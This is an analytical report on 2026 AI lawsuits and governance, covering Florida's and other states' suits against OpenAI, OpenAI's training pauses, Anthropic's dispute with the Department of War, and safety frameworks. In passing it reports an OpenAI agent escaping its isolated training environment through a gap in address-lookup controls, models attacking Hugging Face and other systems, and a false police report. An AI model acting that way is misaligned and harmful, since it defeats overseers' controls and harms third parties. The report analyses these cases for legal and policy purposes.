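With these invented numbers, police would receive the names of five more attackers under the looser criteria, along with 2,000 more people who were planning nothing. That could be worthwhile if officers respond carefully, but it could also overwhelm them or put harmless people in danger. The families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If that is true, OpenAI was worried about a real problem. But it is a weaker reason for not reporting Van Rootselaar if, as the families also allege, trained investigators had already singled out her account and recommended a report.

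Lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking for dangerous users, just as they may discourage safety testing. OpenAI's flag is central evidence in both cases, and a company that never scanned its users' conversations would have no flag to disclose. Companies could reduce their legal risk by monitoring less, deleting records sooner or keeping reviewers from writing down their concerns. They would then ban fewer dangerous users and report fewer to the police.

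Negligence law limits this incentive, because a company can be liable for a danger it should have known about. Doe's complaint relies on that principle when it refers to users who OpenAI "knew or should have known" were likely to cause harm. Still, a plaintiff will usually find it easier to prove what a company's employees wrote than what they would have found by looking. A legislature could protect companies that review flagged accounts carefully and record their reasons, even if a decision not to report turns out to be wrong. It could also require a minimum level of monitoring, but that would mandate the scanning that users objected to in 2025.

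## How have companies' own warnings and pauses been used against them in court?

Florida, eight other states and a group of nonprofits asked courts in 2026 to restrict how AI companies develop new models. They relied partly on what the companies and their executives had said about the dangers of AI. As of December, no court appears to have granted or rejected any of these requests.

The plaintiffs want injunctions, which are court orders that require or forbid an action. Because an injunction controls future conduct, a company's forecast about its own technology can matter more in these cases than in a negligence suit over a past injury.

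Such a forecast is usually admissible. Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that someone offers to prove that what it says is true, but a party can use its opponent's own statements. Lawyers call these statements admissions even if the speaker conceded nothing, and the company can still explain or contradict them. Florida's rule also covers what employees say about their work while they hold the job. California's rule is narrower and generally requires that the speaker had authority to speak for the company.

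### Florida's suit against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Uthmeier also alleges a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the other claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation.

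PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking damages, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum civil penalty would be $200 million.

In its June case against OpenAI, Florida relied mainly on the company's reassurances. It quoted OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", cited posts telling parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and alleged that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous. It also argued that Florida's courts have power over the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, because the Foundation publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules that apply to ChatGPT in Florida.

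On 28 September Uthmeier turned to OpenAI's warnings. He asked for a temporary injunction, which would last while the case continues. Under the orders that WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists, OpenAI would have to stop:

- developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval from a third party
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
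- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without first giving written notice of its practices
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes it lacks
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

### How Florida argues from OpenAI's words

Florida supports the first of these orders largely with statements by people at OpenAI. To show the danger, it quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, who in September described "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He also said he did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

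Florida then quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that he believed "broader interventions are required". It takes its standard from Altman, who told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control.

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports Florida's conclusion that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" the injunction. Florida adds that the defendants asked the government to "tie them to the mast", like Odysseus, whose sailors tied him up so that he could not follow the Sirens. In a video released the same day, Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request for an injunction if he had meant what he said about slowing down, according to *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* (Free Press Journal).

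The claim of endorsement is overstated. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". An order against OpenAI alone would leave Anthropic and Google free to continue, so someone could sincerely support a general slowdown and still oppose Florida's motion.

Altman's UN statement is more useful to Florida, because the quoted words describe what OpenAI should do regardless of its rivals' actions. But they leave open who judges whether the case for a model is strong enough, and Florida wants an independent third party to decide.

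The speakers' positions also affect how the court can use their words. Altman is a defendant, and Pachocki was discussing his own field of work. A judge would have to consider whether Christiano was speaking for himself rather than for the Foundation. Florida also quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. His warnings are not OpenAI's admissions, because he no longer worked for OpenAI, so Florida would probably need him to testify.

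Florida's courts normally require anyone seeking a temporary injunction to show, among other things, that they will probably win the case and that money could not repair the harm they face. Uthmeier argues that the consumer law requires only a "clear legal right" to relief, and that he can establish this right by showing that he will probably win. If the judge agrees, Florida won't have to prove irreparable harm, so it won't need the warnings of catastrophe for that purpose. The motion would then depend more on whether OpenAI misled consumers or otherwise broke the law.

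OpenAI had tried to move the suit to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court because she found that the federal court lacked jurisdiction over Florida's consumer claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*), and no ruling appears to have followed by December.

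### Two readings of OpenAI's training pause

On 25 September, three days before Florida's motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had used a gap in the controls on looking up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot from the isolated environment where OpenAI was training it.

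This was OpenAI's second pause in less than three months. The first was the two-week halt to reinforcement learning announced in August. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

Florida can present the September pause as an admission that continuing was unsafe. OpenAI can present it as proof that no order is needed, since the company stopped before Florida asked. Pusateri said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". However, the pause and the proposed order differ in who can end them and in what they cover:

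| | OpenAI's pause | Florida's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The most capable ones | Any new AI model |
| Who decides that work can resume | OpenAI | An independent third party |
| Duration | Until OpenAI is confident in its safeguards | While the lawsuit continues |
| Consequence of resuming too soon | No court penalty | Possible punishment for contempt of court |

The pause is fairly weak as an admission, because a company may stop as a precaution before it knows how serious a problem is. Florida's courts also don't accept later safety measures as proof of earlier negligence or defects. If OpenAI denied that it could stop training, however, the state could still use the pause to show that it can.

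OpenAI also cannot count on the pause to end the case. US courts dismiss a case as moot when there is nothing left to decide, but they hold that voluntarily stopping the disputed conduct does not by itself make a case moot. Otherwise, a defendant could stop when sued, wait for the court to dismiss the suit and then start again.

The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953). The government sued over a man who sat on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned after the suits began. The Court held that the cases were not moot, but it upheld the trial court's refusal to issue an injunction because the government had not shown a real danger that he would repeat the conduct.

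A Florida judge applying state law may follow that reasoning but does not have to. If the judge does, OpenAI's pause would not end the lawsuit but could still defeat the motion. The outcome would depend on how likely OpenAI was to resume without adequate safeguards.

Florida has some evidence on that point. OpenAI resumed training after the August pause, and the September escape followed within weeks. In November the company asked METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that training had resumed or soon would. OpenAI could answer that it stopped again when it found the problem and has since brought in outside assessors. But those assessors cannot prevent a training run from starting, so OpenAI's promise remains the main protection against a premature restart.

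### The eight states' suits

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) lists the complaints. The states allege violations of their consumer protection laws, and most of the reported claims concern harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers it allegedly coached to hurt themselves or others.

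The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court would struggle to enforce that order because researchers have no agreed test of such alignment. The court would also need to define "self-improving", and might borrow the self-improvement thresholds in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

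According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They therefore rely more on the company's reassurances than on its warnings. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", but that does not show what OpenAI believed.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. All the incidents in the complaints may predate August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. That could weaken the case for an injunction, as the September pause might in Florida. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

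The states' suits could end without any court deciding what OpenAI's statements prove. In August Meta settled claims by nearly every state over young people's use of social media. It agreed to stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, then urged competitors to adopt similar ones. A settlement with OpenAI could become a reference point in the same way, although it would bind only OpenAI. At the start of December the suits were less than two months old, and reportedly no court had ruled on them.

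### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News. Their request goes further than Florida's motion, which would let development continue with outside approval.

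Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* is based on a California statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits allege that the companies' practices create a public nuisance by endangering health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld a public nuisance order making three companies pay to remove lead paint hazards from older homes. The companies had promoted the paint for interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The ruling helps the nonprofits, whose case also relies on what the defendants knew. But the paint was already in the homes, while the nonprofits mainly want to prevent future harm. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance, but they usually require proof that the harm is likely.

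The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of the defendants' models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), but money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

The complaint opens with warnings from the defendants and their leaders, which vary greatly in value:

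| Source | Warning in the complaint | Limit as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will probably lead to the end of the world (2015) | OpenAI had not yet released any model |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" (2025) | Covers AI as a whole and names no model |
| Anthropic | The insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (2026) | Gives the scale of harm, not its likelihood |
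| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" (2014) | Musk did not yet run an AI company |
| Google DeepMind | Human-level AI is plausible by 2030 and could destroy humanity (2025) | Concerns systems that did not yet exist |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superhuman AI raises concerns about misuse and human control | Gives no probability |

The nonprofits write that the defendants give "terrifying and intolerably high odds" of disaster. That description fits Amodei's estimate, but the quoted statement from Zuckerberg includes no odds. A judge would have to weigh the evidence against each company separately, because Amodei's opinion is not an admission by Meta.

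Actual incidents are stronger evidence than these forecasts. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the nonprofits cite an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to Philadelphia police. The incidents they name at the start of the complaint involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they offer less support for an order against Google, Meta or SpaceX.

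By December the case was only a few weeks old, and no ruling had been reported.

### Whether a warning can justify an order

A general warning does not prove a specific danger. Altman's fears about superhuman AI do not show that OpenAI's next model will escape, or that ChatGPT will injure a particular user. Judge Seeborg drew a related distinction in *Lyons v. OpenAI* by focusing on the specific risks the company knew about.

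Amodei's estimate shows how much a court would have to fill in. Suppose his 25% chance falls evenly over ten years and the five companies in the nonprofits' suit. Each company's share would be:

25% ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.5% a year

Amodei gave no such breakdown, and the real danger would be unlikely to be spread so evenly. The companies could call the result speculation. The nonprofits could answer that no regulator would license a factory with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. They could also argue that the recent incidents show the danger is more than a prediction.

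The warnings are also opinions. A court can admit a party's opinion without accepting it as true, and a judge would probably want test results and expert witnesses before stopping a whole field of research. Executives may have commercial reasons to sound alarmed, since a dangerous technology sounds powerful and new rules may burden their rivals. Florida can reply that Pachocki's opinion rests on internal evidence the public has not seen, and demand that evidence from OpenAI. The warnings are better proof that OpenAI's leaders foresaw a danger than that the danger is real, and that foresight is relevant to negligence and to Altman's personal liability.

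Public warnings make Florida's deception claim harder to prove in one respect. If Altman told the UN that advanced AI could be uncontrollable, OpenAI can argue that it did not hide the risk. Florida can answer that parents saw advertisements calling ChatGPT safe, not the UN speech. That argument would support an order to change the advertisements, but not one to stop OpenAI from training new models.

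Florida's power over work done in other states is also doubtful. Tom's Hardware points out that injunctions under the state's consumer law are "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Florida could argue that a court with authority over a company can sometimes control what it does elsewhere, but the US Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business outside its borders. A narrower order could bar OpenAI from offering Floridians any new model that lacked outside approval. This problem is smaller for the nonprofits because they sued in California, where Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are based.

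Courts may also prefer to leave such a large question to elected officials. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeals court declined to use the unfair competition law to settle a complex dispute over healthcare finance. The AI companies could argue that California chose its policy when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the milder SB 53.

The nonprofits have a good answer to part of that argument. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court explained that companies are protected if a statute permits their conduct, but not merely because no statute forbids it. SB 53 does not permit companies to create a public nuisance. A judge could accept this and still doubt that a court should halt development at five companies, because the court would then have to decide which models count as new and when work could resume.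 Florida's request for outside approval would be easier to administer, though the court would still need to choose the evaluator and the standard.

### Why share-offering documents matter

Anthropic's warning about insurance comes from a registration statement, which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed the amended version on 10 November, and the nonprofits quoted it two days later. The warning supports their request for an injunction because courts are more willing to order a company to stop when money could not repair the damage. If the whole insurance industry could not cover a catastrophe, the victims would probably not be compensated for most of their losses.

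Executives can choose how alarming to be in a speech, but securities law limits that choice in a registration statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document contains a false statement about something important or misleads by leaving out a fact. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. It therefore takes a legal risk by hiding a danger or giving false assurances about one.

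Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 each without disclosing that its models have broken into outside computer systems. When the news comes out, the price falls to $70. Investors could seek up to $30 a share, or $3 billion in total. Describing the problem frankly before the sale might lower the initial share price, but it would remove much of that liability.

A warning may not protect a company in court if it describes a danger as only possible when that danger has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors continue a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, over its warnings about privacy risks. The investors alleged that Alphabet had already discovered a serious privacy flaw and had not disclosed it. If an Anthropic model did send a false report to the Philadelphia police, as the nonprofits allege, the company would have good reason not to describe loss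 of control as purely hypothetical.

Presenting an assurance as an opinion gives a company limited protection. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. A company that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" might therefore have to disclose tests suggesting that they were not.

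These rules make it hard for a company selling shares to play down its warnings to avoid suits like the nonprofits'. They also encourage lawyers to list every risk they can think of, so Anthropic could argue that a warning its lawyers included to satisfy securities law shows little about what its managers expect. The nonprofits could answer that the insurance warning is unusually specific and that nobody forced Anthropic to word it so strongly.

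Securities law protects investors by requiring disclosure. It does not require a safer product, so Anthropic can comply by accurately describing a possible catastrophe while continuing to build the models that might cause one.

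## When have governments adopted or refused a company's own governance rules?

Governments have accepted companies' own governance rules when the rules limited the company. In 2025, Delaware and California made the powers of OpenAI's board safety committee a condition of the company's restructuring. But the US government refused to accept two restrictions Anthropic placed on military use of its models. In 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) punished Anthropic for keeping them by excluding it from the department's contracts.

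### What Delaware and California required of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain.

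The attorneys general of Delaware and California could resist OpenAI's restructuring plan because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California persuaded OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In late October 2025, both agreed not to object to the revised plan, subject to conditions.

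The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee could already stop a release. In the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the parties agreed that the committee "has and will continue to have" this power, even if a model is below the risk thresholds that would block its release. But the committee's authority came from a board resolution of September 2024, which the board could presumably have changed on its own. The two states added several protections:

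- The committee must remain part of the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the for-profit company.
- The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions that affect safety and security.
- On those subjects, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

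Advance notice gives the attorney general time to object, but the memorandum does not require his consent to the change. For some larger changes, such as a new mission or a transfer of control, OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice and pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review them.

The only parties to the California memorandum are OpenAI and the state's attorney general, who must take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum gives users and employees no right to sue and sets no fine for a breach. Neither party can end it alone. In Delaware, Attorney General Kathy Jennings would handle enforcement. She said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

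The states made OpenAI keep a particular decision-maker, but they did not adopt OpenAI's capability thresholds. OpenAI can still rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and the committee does not have to use its power. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The two boards also overlap heavily. The states required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply.

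The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, later testified that the committee had delayed releases, which partly answers Weissman. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the Hugging Face attack, but it does not appear to have said whether the committee ordered or approved the training pauses or the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Management could have made these 2026 decisions without the committee, so they are not evidence that the states' conditions work.

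### Whether OpenAI's founding promises were enforceable

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk tried to enforce older and less formal promises. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He argued that its other founders had promised to keep it a nonprofit, and that his donations had created a charitable trust, so OpenAI could use the money only for the agreed charitable purpose.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She thought it debatable whether the founders' emails and other messages had created a trust or a contract.

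The 2026 trial appears to have left that question open. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court did not need to decide whether the founding promises were enforceable or whether OpenAI had broken them.

Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California already had legal authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, so they did not first have to prove that a binding promise existed, as a donor relying on old emails would. OpenAI needed to satisfy them to restructure without their opposition, and they used that position to get new promises in writing.

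### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. At least one of the companies already had, or had promised, each of these measures.

| Term | What the companies already did | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | All six had published a safety framework with some form of accountability, counting SpaceXAI's under its earlier name, xAI | Little, unless a company's existing controls were weak |
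| Outside auditor or evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators 17 days earlier | A similar but looser promise from the other four |
| Board committee | OpenAI had one that could stop a release; Anthropic's board approved changes to its policy | Potentially the most, since few companies had explained who could veto a release |

A board committee's value depends on its powers. OpenAI's committee can overrule management, but one that only receives reports would add little, because METR had already found accountability arrangements in every framework.

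By signing, the White House endorsed measures the companies had largely designed themselves. Unlike the attorneys general in the case of OpenAI's committee, it did not take on enforcement. Illinois will go further by legally requiring an annual audit.

In November, OpenAI announced four outside assessments and linked them to the accord, which is the clearest follow-up so far. The other signatories do not appear to have published comparable programmes under the accord. Anthropic's arrangement with METR came from its earlier pledge.

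### Anthropic's two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 under Anthropic's usage policy, the rules its customers agree to follow. The version for the Department of War was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would use deadly force without human control.

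The department accepted these limits for a time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

That autumn, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the department demanded permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

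Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic has special knowledge of how reliable its models are, but its view of surveillance law is closer to a political judgement, which a government could more reasonably claim the right to make.

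The department objected to letting a supplier forbid something the law allows. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, similarly argues that a company makes operations less predictable by keeping control over lawful military uses.

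This is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier. Amodei had accepted this and repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits are about what the government did beyond changing suppliers.

### How the government punished Anthropic

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow Claude to be used for all lawful purposes. If the company refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

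Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a broad ban.

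On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713. Each lets the department exclude a risky supplier from certain purchases. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California and the Section 4713 designation in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

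| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
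| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at hidden attacks, such as malicious code from a foreign intelligence service. She did not think Anthropic's open insistence on a contract term made it a likely saboteur. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court found her view of Anthropic's motives reasonable but thought motive irrelevant under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product simply by training it to refuse certain tasks.

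The courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the department was using it. The usage policy was only a contractual promise, and the department tested each new model before approving it. Katsas was concerned about what Anthropic might train into a model before delivery. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might not work as expected.

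These findings can both be true. Anthropic might be unable to alter the model now in use but able to train the next one to refuse more requests. The department's tests would probably catch frequent refusals but could miss a refusal that occurred only in a rare combat situation.

Katsas could also point to past refusals. Government lawyers in the California case cited one from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the commercial model, so the incident is weak evidence about the version Anthropic built for national security users. Lin also found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

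Lin and the majority in Washington disagreed over free speech, and the statutes do not explain that disagreement. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions. Lin found retaliation because the department had complained in its risk memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also cited an email sent to Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, in which the official who had written the memorandum discussed a new contract and said they were "very close". The majority answered that the department had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and had excluded it only after it rejected the contract term.

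Lin better explains the measures as a whole. A dispute over one contract term can explain why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why the government told the housing finance regulator and the Treasury to stop too. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, which the dispute explains more easily.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warning that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review says the majority's reasoning could also cover ordinary software features, such as a supplier's ability to cut off a customer who does not pay.

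Together, the rulings left Anthropic shut out of Department of War contracts. Defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department but can use it elsewhere, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one covering every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided by December.

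Neither court said that the government must accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Even a complete victory would therefore protect Anthropic from punishment but would not bind the military to its policy.

### What happened to other companies' contracts

On 9 January 2026, before the Department of War broke with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. This made a demand from one negotiation a standard term for the department's AI suppliers.

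OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memorandum that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his description needs independent support. OpenAI's safeguards restrict the military in the way Anthropic's policy did only if they can stop a use that the law permits.

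Google also signed a contract with the Pentagon, although 600 employees had signed a letter urging the company not to give in. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, describes the contract's wording as so loose that the Pentagon can do what it wants. This is limited evidence of what the contract allows, because thezvi is a critic summarising another critic, Andreas Kirsch.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade associations also filed one. Anthropic's limits therefore had support in the industry, but its largest rivals still sold to the department.

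New purchasing restrictions also bar contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers indirect uses, such as an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to avoid the risk, which would give the narrower exclusion some of the effect of the broad ban that Lin struck down.

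### What decides between adoption and refusal

Most of these outcomes depend on whether the rule limits the company or the state. On 29 September, Trump's administration welcomed Anthropic's signature on an accord about the company's own controls, four days after winning the right to exclude Anthropic over its limits on the military. Party politics is a possible alternative explanation, since Jennings and Bonta are Democrats and Trump is a Republican, but it doesn't explain why the same administration treated the two sets of rules differently.

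The Department of War had nevertheless worked under those limits for months, so governments do not always refuse such rules. Bargaining power helps explain the change. By February 2026, as Hegseth said at the meeting, the department had other suppliers willing to accept its terms. Anthropic could afford to refuse a $200 million agreement, but the government could also threaten its sales to other agencies and to every company that worked with the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

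OpenAI was in a weaker position with the attorneys general because a lawsuit from either could have delayed its restructuring. But it could offer to stay in California. The state's memorandum refers repeatedly to jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters there and to give notice before moving them. The conditions were also easy for OpenAI to accept because its committee already had the most important power.

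Anthropic's bargaining position improved after it announced Mythos in April. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began using the model that month despite the exclusion. The terms do not appear to be public, but if Anthropic kept its two limits, the government accepted restrictions on itself when it had no good substitute.

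## Has private governance become de facto standard-setting?

Companies have so far created one minimal de facto standard, which is that leading AI developers publish a safety framework. By the end of 2025 the best-known American developers all had one, although no US law yet required one. They have not agreed on what a framework must contain, which matters more for public safety.

### Four conditions for a de facto standard

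A company's rule is a de facto standard if most companies with comparable models follow it, no law requires them to, departing from it harms a company, and outsiders use it to judge other companies. The harm might be lost customers, staff or credibility. A rule can meet this definition whether companies copied it from each other or arrived at it separately.

| | Most companies follow it | No law requires it | Departing from it is costly | Outsiders use it as a benchmark | Verdict |
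|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a framework | Yes, among leading US developers | True until January 2026 | Somewhat | Yes | A de facto standard by late 2025, now partly law |
| Particular capability thresholds | No, the levels differ | True | Rarely | Mainly to judge the company that wrote them | Not a standard |
| Particular safeguards | Only in broad outline | Partly true, since EU law requires adequate cybersecurity | Unclear | Sometimes | Not yet a standard |
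| Restricted release | At least two companies, for hacking | True | Unclear | Beginning to | An emerging practice |
| Pausing | No | True | Rarely | Yes | Not a standard |

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, cites the twelve published frameworks as evidence of "a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices". The consensus is mostly that companies should have a framework. It is also weaker outside the United States. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the Seoul promise nor published a framework. The companies that made the promise but missed it apparently faced few consequences.

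Capability thresholds do not meet the test for a de facto standard because companies set them at different levels and can easily change them. Even companies' similarly worded thresholds for biological weapons use different baselines. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August.

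Companies' safeguards are more alike, at least for protecting model weights. The Frontier Model Forum has also published a shared scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards against hacking, but two companies could give the same failure the same rating and respond differently.

Restricted release is less widely adopted. Anthropic and OpenAI are not most of the industry, and it is unclear what a rival would lose by releasing a comparable model to everyone.

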